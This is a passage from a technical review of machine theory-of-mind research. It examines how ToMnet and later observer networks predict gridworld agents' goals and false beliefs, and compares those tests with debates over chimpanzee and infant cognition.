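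Armstrong and Mindermann accept this for agents known to be rational. They cite Amin and Singh, who found that watching an optimal agent in a wide enough range of environments reveals its rewards up to harmless differences, such as whether they have all been doubled. When the planner is also unknown, more environments may not help, because the actor who is perfectly bad at getting what she wants will be just as bad at it in all of them.

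People nevertheless judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone could not have taught them these. They suggest building a few of these assumptions into the machine and learning the rest, including an agent's particular biases, from data.

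A generator builds in assumptions about what rational behaviour looks like and which desires are common, for example by making every agent run value iteration and strongly prefer one of four objects. An observer trained on these agents will infer that an agent which keeps ending up at the pink square wants it, even if the agent is clumsy and was trying to avoid it.

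## Tests on new agents from the same generator

Most published experiments measure how quickly an observer works out which agent it is watching, which can be slow even when the observer shares all of the generator's assumptions. Researchers train the observer on some agents, generate new ones with the same program, and check how well it predicts them from a few episodes.

### Planners seen once, in glimpses, or not at all

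Rabinowitz and colleagues ran three such experiments with the planning agents. In the first, they gave ToMnet one complete episode of an agent's behaviour, then the opening position of a new maze. ToMnet predicted the agent's first move, the object the agent would consume, and the squares it would cross on the way. The researchers report that the predictions "qualitatively matched" the agents' behaviour, but they give worked examples instead of an accuracy figure.

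The second experiment was harder because ToMnet had only zero to ten snapshots of the agent, each consisting of one board and the single move the agent made there, and one move is weak evidence. Suppose an agent steps up on a board without walls, where the pink object is straight above it, the orange one is above and to the left, and the other two are below. A pink-seeker always makes this move. An orange-seeker makes it half the time, because going left first is just as short and these agents choose at random between equally good moves. The odds are therefore two to one in favour of pink. If the agent then steps right on another board, where pink is to the right and orange to the left, only pink remains possible. An ideal observer can sometimes identify the favourite from two snapshots. ToMnet gave the agent's true next move a higher probability as the number of snapshots increased.

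Even with no snapshots, ToMnet predicted moves better than chance, because planners behave alike in many positions. They walk out of corners, for instance, and an agent shut in with a single object takes it, since ending the episode stops the move penalties. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent whose past moves suggest it prefers the pink object is shut in with the blue one, and ToMnet predicts that it will take blue. ToMnet makes the same prediction about an agent it has never observed, so it may simply have learned that enclosed agents take what is there, rather than reasoned that this agent can't reach its goal.

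The agents in these experiments also varied little in behaviour. Each has its own reward function, but the Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=0.01$ puts at least nine tenths of the reward on one object for about 94 per cent of agents. That object is then worth at least 0.8 more than any other. With a penalty of 0.01 per move, this difference would justify a detour of 80 moves, and an episode lasts at most 31. Nearly every agent therefore behaves like one of four types, one for each object colour. An observer trained on a few dozen agents has in effect trained on all four types, but not on the test arrangements of walls and objects, so these experiments test generalisation to new layouts much more than to new agents.

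### Agents that avoid walking

The third experiment added the step-averse agents, which lose 0.5 reward for every move. No object is worth more than 1, so such an agent will go at most two moves out of its way for its favourite. ToMnet was given zero to five complete episodes of each agent and had to infer both its object preferences and its movement penalty.

An agent that passes up a close object to fetch a distant orange one can't be step-averse and evidently likes orange. After a single episode of this kind, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for orange from every starting square of a new maze. After an episode in which the agent took the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet's predictions for green were less confident, and it generally predicted that the agent would take something nearby.

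The second prediction is reasonable but not obviously right, because a short walk has two plausible explanations. On the simplified figures given earlier, an agent that has once taken the nearest object is equally likely to be step-averse or to have had its favourite close by. An ideal observer would therefore split its prediction about evenly between green and the nearest object on a new board where green is not the nearest. The published map shows only the most probable object for each square, so readers can't check whether ToMnet's prediction was split this evenly.

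Rabinowitz and colleagues compare this inference with children's ability to reason jointly about costs and rewards. It is the most impressive of the three results with planners, since the same action leads to different predictions depending on what else the agent could have taken. Still, one could predict about as well by expecting the same colour again if the agent passed up something nearer, and otherwise expecting whatever is nearest. This rule uses only colour and distance, so it would fail if distance were not the only cost, for example if some squares were slippery or dangerous, but this generator makes no such squares.

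### Agents that are themselves trained networks

The planners follow a known algorithm, so a person could have written an inverse planner for them. It would be much harder to write one for the neural-network agents, which have to visit a subgoal before consuming their favourite object.

Rabinowitz and colleagues used three species in this experiment: sighted agents with memory, sighted agents without memory, and blind agents, which can remember only their own actions and rewards. The training set had 120 agents, 40 of each species, and the test set had another 120.

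ToMnet received no species labels, but its predictions for the same board changed correctly depending on which agent's episodes it had seen. It predicted that a blind agent would carry on until it hit a wall and then turn, that a sighted agent without memory would consume objects as it came across them, and that an agent with memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

Learning the agent model from data has a real advantage here, because an inverse planner that assumed good eyesight and sensible routes would predict the blind agents badly. But these agents also complicate the question of goal attribution, because they have no way of steering towards their favourite object, the one they were rewarded for consuming in training. They made up a third of the test agents, and predicting them well meant learning how they move. Knowing their favourite objects would hardly have helped.

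To measure what each module contributed, the researchers also trained observers without the character net, without the mental-state net, and without either. The table gives their average losses on new agents, with the losses on the training agents in brackets.

| Modules present | Next action | Objects consumed | Squares occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 (1.14) | 0.36 (0.34) | 2.53 (2.48) |
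| Character net only | 0.86 (0.84) | 0.16 (0.19) | 2.21 (2.23) |
| Mental-state net only | 0.98 (0.83) | 0.30 (0.32) | 2.29 (2.36) |
| Both | 0.73 (0.72) | 0.14 (0.16) | 2.04 (2.16) |

A loss of 1.12 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.33 for the true action, and a loss of 0.73 to about 0.48, compared with 0.2 for uniform guessing. Past episodes account for nearly all the improvement in predicting consumption, as expected if they reveal the agent's favourite colour. The current episode also matters for predicting the next action, because a good prediction depends on whether the agent has already reached the subgoal and what it has seen so far.

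It is unknown how far 0.73 is from the best possible loss. The random agents had an exact Bayesian formula to compare with, but trained networks have none. The agents' training encouraged them to act somewhat randomly, and no observer could predict that part of their behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues also didn't compare ToMnet with an inverse planner or with a simple rule such as "the same colour as last time". The losses show that past and current episodes both contain useful information and that ToMnet extracts some of it, but not in what form.

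The complete observer predicts new agents' actions almost as well as those of the agents it trained on, and its other two losses are slightly lower on the new agents. The reported losses have no error bars, so these small differences may be noise, but nothing suggests that the new agents were harder to predict. ToMnet had therefore not memorised individual agents, but it also encountered little in the new agents that it had not seen in training.

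The one clear exception is the observer with only a mental-state net, whose action loss rises from 0.83 to 0.98 on new agents. It had no past episodes to characterise an agent from. Perhaps it learned to recognise particular training agents from their first few moves, which would not help with new ones.

### Thirty networks in four colours

The figure of 120 test agents overstates how many are independent, because each network appears four times, with its colour channels swapped to give it a different favourite. Each set therefore contains 30 separately trained networks, ten per species. The pink-seeking version of a network moves exactly as the blue-seeking version would if the colours on the board were swapped accordingly.

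With arbitrary colours, this probably does little harm beyond making the sample smaller than it looks. But it guarantees that every style of movement occurs equally often with every preference. Outside such a generator, the two may well be correlated, as when people walking to a train move faster than people walking to a park. An observer trained on these agents has no chance to learn that how someone moves can be a clue to what they want.

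Selection narrowed the population further, because neither set includes the 13 lowest-earning networks of every 33. Those agents are the most likely to behave oddly, such as by circling the subgoal or getting stuck behind a wall, so an observer that assumes sensible goal-seeking would be most likely to mispredict them.

### Later observers and what was new to them

Several groups have since tried to improve on ToMnet, usually with a new architecture but the same style of test. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trait-ToM, an observer that changes how it makes predictions according to an agent's character. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), by much the same team, introduced ToMMY, an observer with a searchable memory. ToMCAT (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) puts a ToMnet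 inside an agent that has to cooperate with others. *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) moved from gridworlds to the map of a real campus.

All four papers test on new episodes, but they differ in what else, if anything, was new.

| Observer | Agents in training | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ToMnet (neural-network agents) | 30 networks, each in four colour versions | 30 more networks from the same training procedure |
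| Trait-ToM (mixed training) | 32 types of programmed actor | New episodes by the same 32 types |
| ToMMY | Programmed actors in three rooms | New episodes, some of them with five rooms |
| ToMCAT | 21 pairs of trained cooks | New episodes with the same trained cooks |
| HiVAE | 100 simulated walkers, 70% of their trips | The other 30% of the same walkers' trips |

The original ToMnet experiment is still among the stricter tests by this measure, because its test agents had at least gone through their own training.

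#### Goals that the past episodes display

Trait-ToM uses an actor's past episodes to generate the weights of two layers of its prediction net, so each actor gets a slightly different predictor. The actors are programs that must collect a key of their favourite colour and then go to a door of the same colour. They differ in favourite colour (four options), field of view (four sizes, from 3×3 to 9×9 squares) and search method. Some wander at random, while others guess where the object is, go and look, and guess again if it isn't there.

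The training data labelled the actor's intention at each moment as finding something, going to it or picking it up. After three past episodes, Trait-ToM identified the current intention of the guess-and-look actors in 82.1 per cent of cases, and ToMnet in 75.9 per cent. They predicted the next action about equally well, at 60.5 and 59.6 per cent, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Both predicted the actor's favourite colour precisely, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to how clearly the past episodes show it. If an actor has three times picked up a red key and taken it to a red door, the observer only has to predict the same colour again.

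ToMMY's task is similar but longer. The actor collects a ball of its favourite colour in the first room, then walks through others where balls of different colours serve as distractions. Besides a summary vector like ToMnet's, ToMMY stores moments from past episodes and retrieves those that resemble the present one. Nguyen and colleagues report that it predicted preferences better. In some tests the current episode had five rooms, although the observers had trained on only three. These episodes do differ from the training ones, but they mainly test how long the observer can retain a colour.

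A system with no deep network can also do well on tasks like these. Mao and colleagues describe CogToM, a cognitive model from 2020 that accurately predicted agents' targets and routes after little observation, on 11-by-11 boards much like ToMnet's. It matches each new case to stored instances. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CogToM also receives the rewards the agent obtained and ToMnet does not. Even so, if matching stored cases is enough to succeed on these boards, success on them is weak evidence that a system is doing anything more elaborate.

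#### When the population arrives in a different order

The most informative results in the Trait-ToM paper come from changing the training schedule. In mixed training, any batch could contain any of the 32 types. In sequential training, the observer trained for 30,000 steps on actors with one combination of search style and field of view, then moved on to the next combination and never returned to an earlier one.

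ToMnet's accuracy on the intentions of the guess-and-look actors fell from 75.9 per cent to 53.4 in one order of presentation and to 46.6 in the other. Trait-ToM's fell from 82.1 to 56.5 and 54.6. Guessing evenly among three intentions would give 33 per cent. Neural networks commonly forget old tasks when they train on new ones, so the problem isn't peculiar to theory of mind. But the population of actors was the same in all three cases, and what the observers learned depended heavily on which actors came last. It is hard to call that a general theory of how agents pursue goals.

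Nguyen and colleagues also used the sequences to measure how accurately an observer predicted actors it had not yet encountered, and Trait-ToM did better than ToMnet. This is one of the few results in this line of work on unfamiliar kinds of agent, although these agents differed only in having a different field of view or using the other search style.

#### Known and unknown teammates

ToMCAT tests whether an agent can act on what its observer has learned. In the cooking game Overcooked, its ToMnet summarises a teammate's behaviour as embeddings, which a second network uses to plan the agent's own moves and predict the teammate's. Sequeira and colleagues defined seven reward profiles, including a cook, a server and a follower that just stays close, and trained a team for each of the 21 pairings of different profiles.

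A delivered soup is worth 20 points. When ToMCAT had four past episodes of its teammate, its team averaged 23.5 points per episode. The average was 14.2 with a version that had only its own profile, and 42.0 for a team of two cooks that had trained together. The embeddings evidently contained information that a planner could use.

The benefit disappeared with "unknown" teammates. ToMCAT's team earned 12.5 points and the version without embeddings again earned 14.2, a difference within the margin of error. These teammates followed the same policies that had produced ToMCAT's training data. They were unknown only in that ToMCAT had no recordings of them when the episode began, so it used its observations from the first 100 steps of the current episode in place of past episodes.

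The researchers attribute the trouble to how they trained ToMCAT. It always received four past episodes in training, so it never learned to cope with fewer. Those recordings also came only from the first 100 steps of an episode. ToMCAT did worse when the researchers let it keep updating its observations after step 100, and they think this restriction is probably why. If they are right, its model of a teammate depended on recordings from the opening phase of the game, and later recordings of the same teammate misled it. That would be a clear case of an observer learning the statistics of its data, and it occurred without any change in the agents.

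#### A score that hardly depends on the route

HiVAE has by far the best figures in this group, but they also need the most caution. Doering and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated walkers its own favourite destinations on a campus map with 3,185 points, and had each make 1,000 trips by the shortest route. The network infers three layers of hidden variables, which Doering and colleagues relate to beliefs, desires and intentions, and then predicts the destination. They measured its accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. A perfect prediction scores 0, and spreading the probability evenly over all 3,185 points scores almost 1.

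| Observer | After 25% of the route | After 95% of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse planner | 0.956 | 0.420 |
| ToMnet | 0.858 | 0.718 |
| HiVAE | 0.104 | 0.102 |

The inverse planner improves as the walker nears the destination, as any method that infers goals from movement should. But HiVAE already predicts about as well as it ever will after a quarter of the route, when many destinations should still be possible. Doering and colleagues list as a limitation that their architecture treats all agents identically, so knowledge of each walker's habits would not explain this. Repeated routes may be part of the explanation. Walkers always take the shortest route, so a test trip will generally match any training trip between the same two places step for step. Yet even a perfect memory of the training routes would often not be enough to identify the destination after the first quarter.

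Two further tests don't clear this up. In one, the walker passes close to its least favourite place on the way to its favourite. HiVAE kept the probability of the nearby place low while the other observers' estimates rose, which Doering and colleagues take as a sign that it uses long-term preferences. In the other, they changed the walkers' preferences substantially. An observer that relied on the old preferences should have done worse, but HiVAE's score changed by only about 0.03. (They report a slight decline in their table but a slight improvement in their text.) They expected no effect on the inverse planner, which uses no history, but near the end of the route it got worse by 0.84, so the new trips probably differed from the old ones in some other way too.

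None of the 100 walkers was new. But for their later structured model, Doering and colleagues withheld from training two of ten patterns of belief about which places are open.

### The objection to a shared distribution

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) present the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, a set of tests modelled on experiments with infants. They criticise the ToMnet evaluation for using the same distribution of episodes in training and testing, which they argue makes it difficult to measure how abstract or flexible an observer's performance is.

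The criticism doesn't apply to ToMnet's main purpose, which is to characterize an unfamiliar individual quickly. ToMnet did this after observing one walk to a distant object, or four episodes of a new network's behavior. A system that deals with many agents of a known kind needs this ability, and it is fair to call it learning about individuals.

These tests don't show whether the observer represents a goal. All twelve combinations of species and favourite colour occurred in both ToMnet's training and test sets. Rabinowitz and colleagues could have left, say, pink-seekers with memory out of training and tested on those. An observer that represents an agent's abilities and favourite colour separately should be able to combine them after seeing pink-seekers without memory and blue-seekers with it. An observer that had learned a separate pattern of behaviour for each combination would have no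 basis for predicting what the new agents do. Nguyen and colleagues could have done the same with their 32 types. This would be a modest test, since each trait would be familiar from training, but it would have distinguished between two observers that score equally well on the tests both groups ran.

Rabinowitz and colleagues once tested on an event that they had kept out of training. The objects swap places while the agent is looking elsewhere, which can leave the agent with a false belief.

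## False-belief tests

Beliefs about everyday things are mostly true, which makes it hard to tell whether an observer takes them into account. If someone believes the milk is in the fridge, an observer who considers only where the milk is will make the same predictions about her movements as one who considers where she thinks it is, unless she is wrong.

The Sally-Anne test, a classic task in child psychology, creates such a case. A child watches a doll called Sally hide a marble and leave the room. Another doll, Anne, then moves the marble, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. A child who allows for what Sally didn't see will pick the old place rather than the place where the child knows the marble is. Infants and apes can't answer such questions, so researchers track where they look in anticipation, or whether an actor's behaviour seems to surprise them.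 Rabinowitz and colleagues took the same approach with ToMnet, because its basic version predicts what an agent will do but doesn't output the agent's beliefs.

### A Sally-Anne test on a gridworld

Rabinowitz and colleagues again used sighted agents with memory, but made one change to their world. When an agent steps on the subgoal, the four other objects instantly swap places at random with probability 0.1. The agent does not see a swap that happens outside its five-by-five window. As before, the researchers tested ToMnet on held-out agents.

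They built the test scenario by hand:

1. The agent starts where it can see the blue object, its favourite.
2. The researchers force it to walk to the right, away from the blue object, until it reaches the subgoal.
3. At that moment the objects either swap places or stay where they are.
4. The researchers read off the agent's probability of stepping left, back towards the place where it saw blue.
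5. They give ToMnet the same recording, along with past episodes that reveal the agent's preference for blue, and read off the probability that ToMnet gives to a step left.

An agent with a five-by-five window sees two squares in every direction, so the researchers could put the swap out of its sight by making the walk longer. The swap still appears in ToMnet's input.

The measure is the relative drop in the probability of turning back:

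$$\Delta\pi_L=\frac{\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{no swap})-\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{swap})}{\pi(\text{left}\mid\text{no swap})}\times 100\%$$

If a swap lowers an agent's probability of stepping left from 0.8 to 0.2, the drop is 75 per cent. When the swap is hidden, the agent's own drop must be zero, because its next move depends on its observations, which a hidden swap doesn't change. When the swap was visible, the agents became far less likely to turn back. ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern, with agents changing course after a visible swap but not after a hidden one.

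It can be rational for an agent to return to where it saw its favourite object, even after a hidden swap. If all rearrangements are equally likely, the object stays in place in a quarter of swaps. Counting the cases with no swap, the chance that it is still where the agent saw it is 92.5 per cent, so even an agent that knew exactly how often swaps happen should go back and look.

### Swaps on ordinary boards

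A hand-made scenario might happen to suit the observer, so Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested swaps on boards from the generator. They let agents act until they reached the subgoal and kept the episodes in which an agent had seen its favourite object along the way. They then made two versions of each, one with a swap and one without, and compared the agent's action probabilities in the two versions by their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

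$$D_{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence is zero when the swap makes no difference and, with natural logarithms, can't exceed 0.69. If an agent would go left with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1, and a swap reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 0.37. The researchers preferred this measure to the KL divergence because it treats both distributions alike and doesn't become very large when one of them gives some outcome almost no probability. They also calculated it for ToMnet's predictions and plotted both results against the distance between the agent and the swap.

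Swaps within two squares often changed the agents' next move, and more distant ones didn't. ToMnet also predicted a larger effect for near swaps, but the predicted effect faded gradually with distance instead of stopping at the edge of the agents' window. All the agents had the same window, so an ideal observer would have learned to predict no effect from a swap three squares away. The gradual fade is therefore an error, although ToMnet's training must have included a great many swaps.

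In another version, the population included agents with windows from three by three to nine by nine squares. ToMnet had to infer an agent's eyesight from its past episodes, and it correctly predicted that distant swaps would affect agents with large windows more than agents with small ones. A seven-by-seven window reaches three squares from the agent and a nine-by-nine window reaches four, so an observer that can't tell which one an agent has should predict an intermediate effect for a swap four squares away. Past behaviour offered little to separate these two kinds of agent.

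An agent can also see a swap without reacting to it immediately. Agents with three-by-three windows reacted much more strongly to a swap right next to them than agents with larger windows did. In one example, an agent with a five-by-five window hardly changed its next move when its favourite object appeared directly above it, though it nearly always went back for the object a step later. Rabinowitz and colleagues suspect that agents with larger windows can react slowly because the object stays in view, while an agent with a tiny window may lose sight of it by taking one step. So to predict next moves well, an observer had to learn these reaction habits as well as how far each agent could see.

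ToMnet's longer-range predictions changed even after hidden swaps. This change was correct, because an agent that returns to the old place finds the wrong object there and looks for the right one. The agents had learned to do this because swaps had occurred in their own training.

### Predicting what the agent would report

These experiments reveal an observer's expectations about an agent's beliefs only when those beliefs affect the agent's behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore added the belief output mentioned earlier, which predicts where the agent would report each object to be.

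The labels were the agents' own reports of positions on the board, which had been scored against the true board during the agents' training. After a hidden swap, an agent kept reporting the old positions. ToMnet predicted these reports from the agents' movements alone. Agents that saw less of the board were more likely to report false positions, and ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern. ToMnet also predicted that agents with nine-by-nine windows would notice changes at a greater distance, though again without a sharp cutoff.

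The agent's memory feeds two separate outputs, one for the report and one for the move, and the report doesn't affect the move. Deleting the report output from a trained agent wouldn't change its route. Learning to report may have influenced what the memory stores, but a report could still be wrong about the information that guides the agent's moves.

ToMnet similarly predicts beliefs and actions through separate outputs on top of shared layers, so it could predict both correctly without using one to work out the other. Testing whether it uses beliefs to predict actions would require changing the belief represented inside the network and checking whether the predicted action also changes.

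Such labels are scarce outside a simulation. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that a system with some access to its own mental states might learn from those instead. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) applies that idea to a deep-learning model of intentions and beliefs.

### Beliefs or distances

ToMnet could have produced most of these results without representing beliefs. It may have learned only that changes beyond a certain distance don't affect an agent's next move, and that this distance varies between agents. In these worlds, that rule works as well as reasoning about beliefs, because an agent sees only what is inside its window, so whether it sees a swap depends entirely on distance.

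Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mind the gap* that, in simulated false-belief tests generally, an observer may succeed by using a combination of positions and distances instead of working out other agents' internal states. They call such a solution a shortcut, meaning a simple rule that earns a high score without the process the researchers had in mind. Their main example is a gridworld in which a subordinate agent learns to take food only when a dominant agent can't see it. The subordinate might have worked out what the dominant sees, but it could also decide using only the dominant's position and orientation relative to the food. Aru and colleagues claim only that the tests allow shortcuts, not that any of the networks they discuss used one.

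A shortcut could also explain the longer-range predictions. An observer could predict an agent's next few steps from the squares around it, and the end of its route from the current location of its favourite colour. After a hidden swap, this observer would predict the same next step but a different later route, as ToMnet did. But the observer would miss that the agent first walks to the old location and finds the wrong object there. The Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't reveal this mistake, because it measures how much a prediction changes but not whether it changes in the right direction. To detect it, one would have to check whether the predicted map marks the path to the old location.

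The relative drop has a related weakness, because it compares an observer's prediction only with the same observer's prediction without a swap. The drop would be zero for an observer that assigned a probability of 0.9 to a step left in both cases, and also for one that assigned it 0.2 in both cases because it couldn't predict where the agent was going. The large drop after visible swaps shows that ToMnet predicted agents would turn back when the object was close, but not that it still predicted this after a longer walk.

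### An observer that never met a swap

The strongest evidence against a simple shortcut comes from a ToMnet trained without swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues recorded the same agents in worlds where the objects never moved, trained a new observer on these recordings, and tested it with swaps. On ordinary boards, its results were qualitatively the same as those of the observer trained with swaps, which they call their most surprising finding. The agents had still experienced swaps in their own training, so swaps were new only to the observer.

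The training loss doesn't constrain this observer's predictions after a swap, so they depend on what it learned from boards where the objects never move. When an agent hasn't yet found its favourite object, its next move doesn't depend on where that object is, and the observer can learn this from millions of examples. When the agent has seen the object and walked on, it remembers the place and returns there after reaching the subgoal. The observer can then find the object's position from either the recording of what the agent passed or the present board. Without swaps these always agree, so the loss doesn't favour either. A hidden swap makes them disagree, and three possible observers then behave as follows.

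| The observer predicts the next move from | On boards without swaps | After a hidden swap |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent last saw its favourite | Correct | Prediction stays the same |
| Where the favourite is now, if the agent has been near that square | Correct | Prediction changes |
| Only the squares near the agent | Often correct | Prediction stays the same |

The result counts against the observer in the middle row and rules out the idea that ToMnet had merely memorised how agents react to swaps. It doesn't distinguish between the other two. On the belief account, ToMnet had learned to track what each agent has seen, because this is the best way to predict when an agent will explore and when it will go straight to an object, and it applied this to hidden swaps. On the distance account, ToMnet had learned from agents still searching for their favourite object that distant objects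 don't affect the next move, and it applied that to swaps.

Training somewhat rewards the observer for doing better than the last row, since looking only at nearby squares would miss the agents that walk back to something they remember. But ToMnet's structure may favour nearby squares anyway, because each of its convolutional layers combines the information on a square with that of its neighbours. Training the same network on agents that see the whole board would be a useful control. If it still predicted little effect from distant swaps, the network's structure would explain part of the result.

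Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that "representational Theory of Mind can arise simply by observing competent agents". This goes further than their experiment, which shows that an observer can learn, without any examples of false beliefs, not to adjust its predictions for a change the agent didn't see. That generalisation is impressive, but a rule about nearby squares would generalise in the same way.

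### The same dispute about apes and infants

Animal psychologists have long disagreed over a very similar question. In one experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one faced each other across a room where a person hid food in one of two cups. The subordinate went for the food more often when the dominant hadn't watched the hiding. It also did so more often when someone moved the food and only the subordinate saw, or when a different dominant that had seen nothing replaced the first. The natural explanation is that the subordinate knew whether the dominant knew where the food was.

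Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, reject that inference. The subordinate could have followed a rule about behaviour, such as avoiding food if the dominant was present and facing it when someone put it there. This rule also covers the new dominant, who was not present. They argue that to conclude that the dominant has seen the food, the subordinate must first notice that the dominant was present and facing it. Anyone who credits the chimpanzee with the idea of seeing therefore also credits it with this behavioural category, which is enough on its own to predict what the dominant will do. More controls of the same kind can't help, because each one adds another behaviour that a rule could use.

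Perner and Ruffman raised a similar objection that infants in false-belief studies might simply have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. Cosmos' *Great apes may be smarter than we've given them credit for* describes this rule as an untested alternative explanation of earlier ape studies.

This objection applies even to the best of the three observers in the table, which predicts from where the agent last saw its favourite. Whether such an observer attributes beliefs depends on how general its criterion for "saw" is. The criterion might cover only objects that were within two squares of the agent. Or the observer might keep a record of each agent's information, update it whatever the reason for the agent's ignorance, and combine it with any goal and any layout. For prediction, such a record would do everything a represented belief should do, so it would be rather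 pedantic not to call it a belief.

Call and Tomasello (2008) concede that a behavioural rule can explain almost any single experiment with chimpanzees. They reply that many different experiments have now studied the same mental state, each giving the animals a highly novel problem. A sceptic then needs a separate rule for every experiment, while one ability would explain them all. This argument doesn't yet support ToMnet, because all the evidence comes from one kind of event, the swap, and in every case the agent misses it because it is too far away.

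### The goggles experiment

Povinelli and Vonk propose a different experiment, adapted from Heyes's 1998 suggestion. A chimpanzee plays with two buckets, one red and one blue. When she puts them over her head, she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then meets two people, each wearing one of the buckets, and begs for food. If she begs from the person wearing the blue bucket, she can't have learned to do so by watching people wearing buckets, because she has never seen anyone wear one. She must have used her own experience to work out what they can see.

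The experiment works only if the cue is arbitrary, so that nothing about the colour red suggests blindness, and the subject has never observed others behaving with that cue. Earlier begging experiments by Povinelli and his colleagues used ordinary opaque buckets and blindfolds. The chimpanzees showed no preference for the person who could see them, but a preference would have proved little, because they could already have learned how people with covered faces behave.

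Kano and colleagues later ran a version of this test with chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, as Cosmos reports. Some of the apes learned up close that a barrier was see-through, and others learned that it was opaque. The two kinds of barrier looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched a video in which an actor saw someone hide an object under one of two boxes and went behind the barrier. While he was there, the object moved to the other box and then disappeared. Only the apes that had learned that the barrier was opaque looked towards the first box, as if expecting him to search there. Eighteen-month-old children had already passed a comparable test with trick blindfolds.

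Andrews argues in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* that such a test would not settle the matter, because it is open to Povinelli and Vonk's own criticisms. She says researchers should stop asking animals to predict behaviour and instead study whether they look for explanations when someone behaves oddly. A chimpanzee could still be using a rule about behaviour in the proposed test. If she found she couldn't do much with the red bucket on, she might expect the same of others without having any concept of seeing. Povinelli later became more pessimistic and described the current approaches in comparative psychology as "doomed to failure".

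### Goggles for a gridworld

Povinelli and Vonk's second condition, that the subject has never observed others with the cue, is much easier to meet with a neural network than with an ape, because researchers have the complete training set and can make sure the cue doesn't occur in it. It is difficult, however, to give ToMnet an experience of its own to reason from, because it always receives the whole board and nothing has ever blocked its view.

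One could change that by training an observer whose own input goes black behind red screens but not behind blue ones, while keeping the agents away from all screens. In the test, an agent would walk behind a screen and the objects would swap. An observer that reasoned from its own case would expect the agent to miss the swap behind red and notice it behind blue. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because the observer might track agents' beliefs very well and still fail. A child has good reason to think that other people's eyes work like her own, whereas nothing in this training connects the observer's black squares with what agents can see. Rabinowitz and colleagues mention restricting the observer's view as a challenge for future work, though their purpose is to model agents who know things that the observer doesn't.

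The belief reports allow another version of the test, which has no counterpart in work with apes. Suppose an agent can receive a coloured mark partway through an episode. A red mark blinds it, and a blue one has no effect. In training, marked agents always stand still while the objects around them swap places, and the observer predicts only their reports. The observer thus learns that red-marked agents go on reporting the old positions and that blue-marked agents report the new ones. It learns how agents move only from unmarked ones.

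The test then uses the familiar scenario, in which an agent sees its favourite object, receives a mark, and reaches the subgoal, and the objects swap places one square away from the agent. An observer that predicts actions through beliefs should predict that a red-marked agent will go back to the old place and a blue-marked one will change course. An observer that relies on distance should make the same prediction for both, because the swap is equally close. The researchers would reverse the meaning of the colours for half of the observers, in case a network treated red and blue differently from the start.

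Povinelli and Vonk could object that a report is also a kind of behaviour, so the observer has seen others act with the cue. This objection matters for whether the observer has a concept of experience. It matters less for prediction, which depends on whether the observer can combine what it learned about an agent's information in one setting with a goal in another. Success would be good evidence that it can, while failure would suggest that it predicts beliefs and actions largely independently.

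Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021), in *Social cognition paradigms ex machinas*, describe first steps towards a collection of human and animal theory-of-mind tests in a shared gridworld. Such a collection could supply the variety of evidence that Call and Tomasello rely on for chimpanzees.

### Later tests of trained networks

*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) is about higher-order theory of mind, which concerns beliefs about other people's beliefs. Language-model researchers now check their question sets for the same rule that Perner and Ruffman suspected in infants. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) lists "last-seen location" among the shortcuts to look for.

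Aru and colleagues doubt that more tests of this sort will be enough if networks also train on them. The Sally-Anne test samples an ability that children developed outside the test. A ToMnet trained on swaps is more like a child who has practised the test, which is another reason to give more weight to the version trained without swaps. Aru and colleagues recommend training in open-ended environments with many different tasks, and looking inside the networks. They also point out that human adults use shortcuts when they are busy with something else, so a network that uses a shortcut can still be relevant to human theory of mind.

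In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) made the network one of the agents. In their gridworld, three or four agents move about and exchange pieces of information. They all see the whole board but hear only their immediate neighbours, so each has to estimate what the others have told one another. Some of the networks kept an explicit table of who knows what. The best of these usually earned more reward than a network with an ordinary memory, but it still earned much less than agents could if they knew exactly what the others knew.

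Sclar and colleagues also built a few test scenarios by hand, as counterparts to the Sally-Anne test. These don't involve hidden swaps, but the results are a reason to be cautious about hand-made tests in general. In one, an agent should go to one place if it remembers hearing a certain piece of information and to another if it doesn't. In a second, it has to assume that two agents out of earshot have exchanged information sensibly. On the smaller board, the best networks succeeded in about a quarter of trials. However, a network that received everyone's true knowledge as part of its input failed both tests completely. It can't have failed because it didn't know what the others knew, so the other networks' failures don't show that they lacked a theory of mind.

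A third scenario was meant to require second-order reasoning, which means working out what one agent thinks another knows. The networks succeeded about 75 per cent of the time, but the simplest network, which had no memory and no estimate of anyone's knowledge, succeeded 74 per cent of the time. Sclar and colleagues suggest that another agent's movements gave the networks feedback as they went along.

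The same check would be easy to run on a version of ToMnet without the mental-state net. That version has no information about where the agent saw the blue object before a hidden swap. If its predictions also stayed the same after distant swaps and changed after near ones, passing this test wouldn't require a record of what the agent had seen.

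## Tests that hold out whole kinds of situation: the AGENT benchmark

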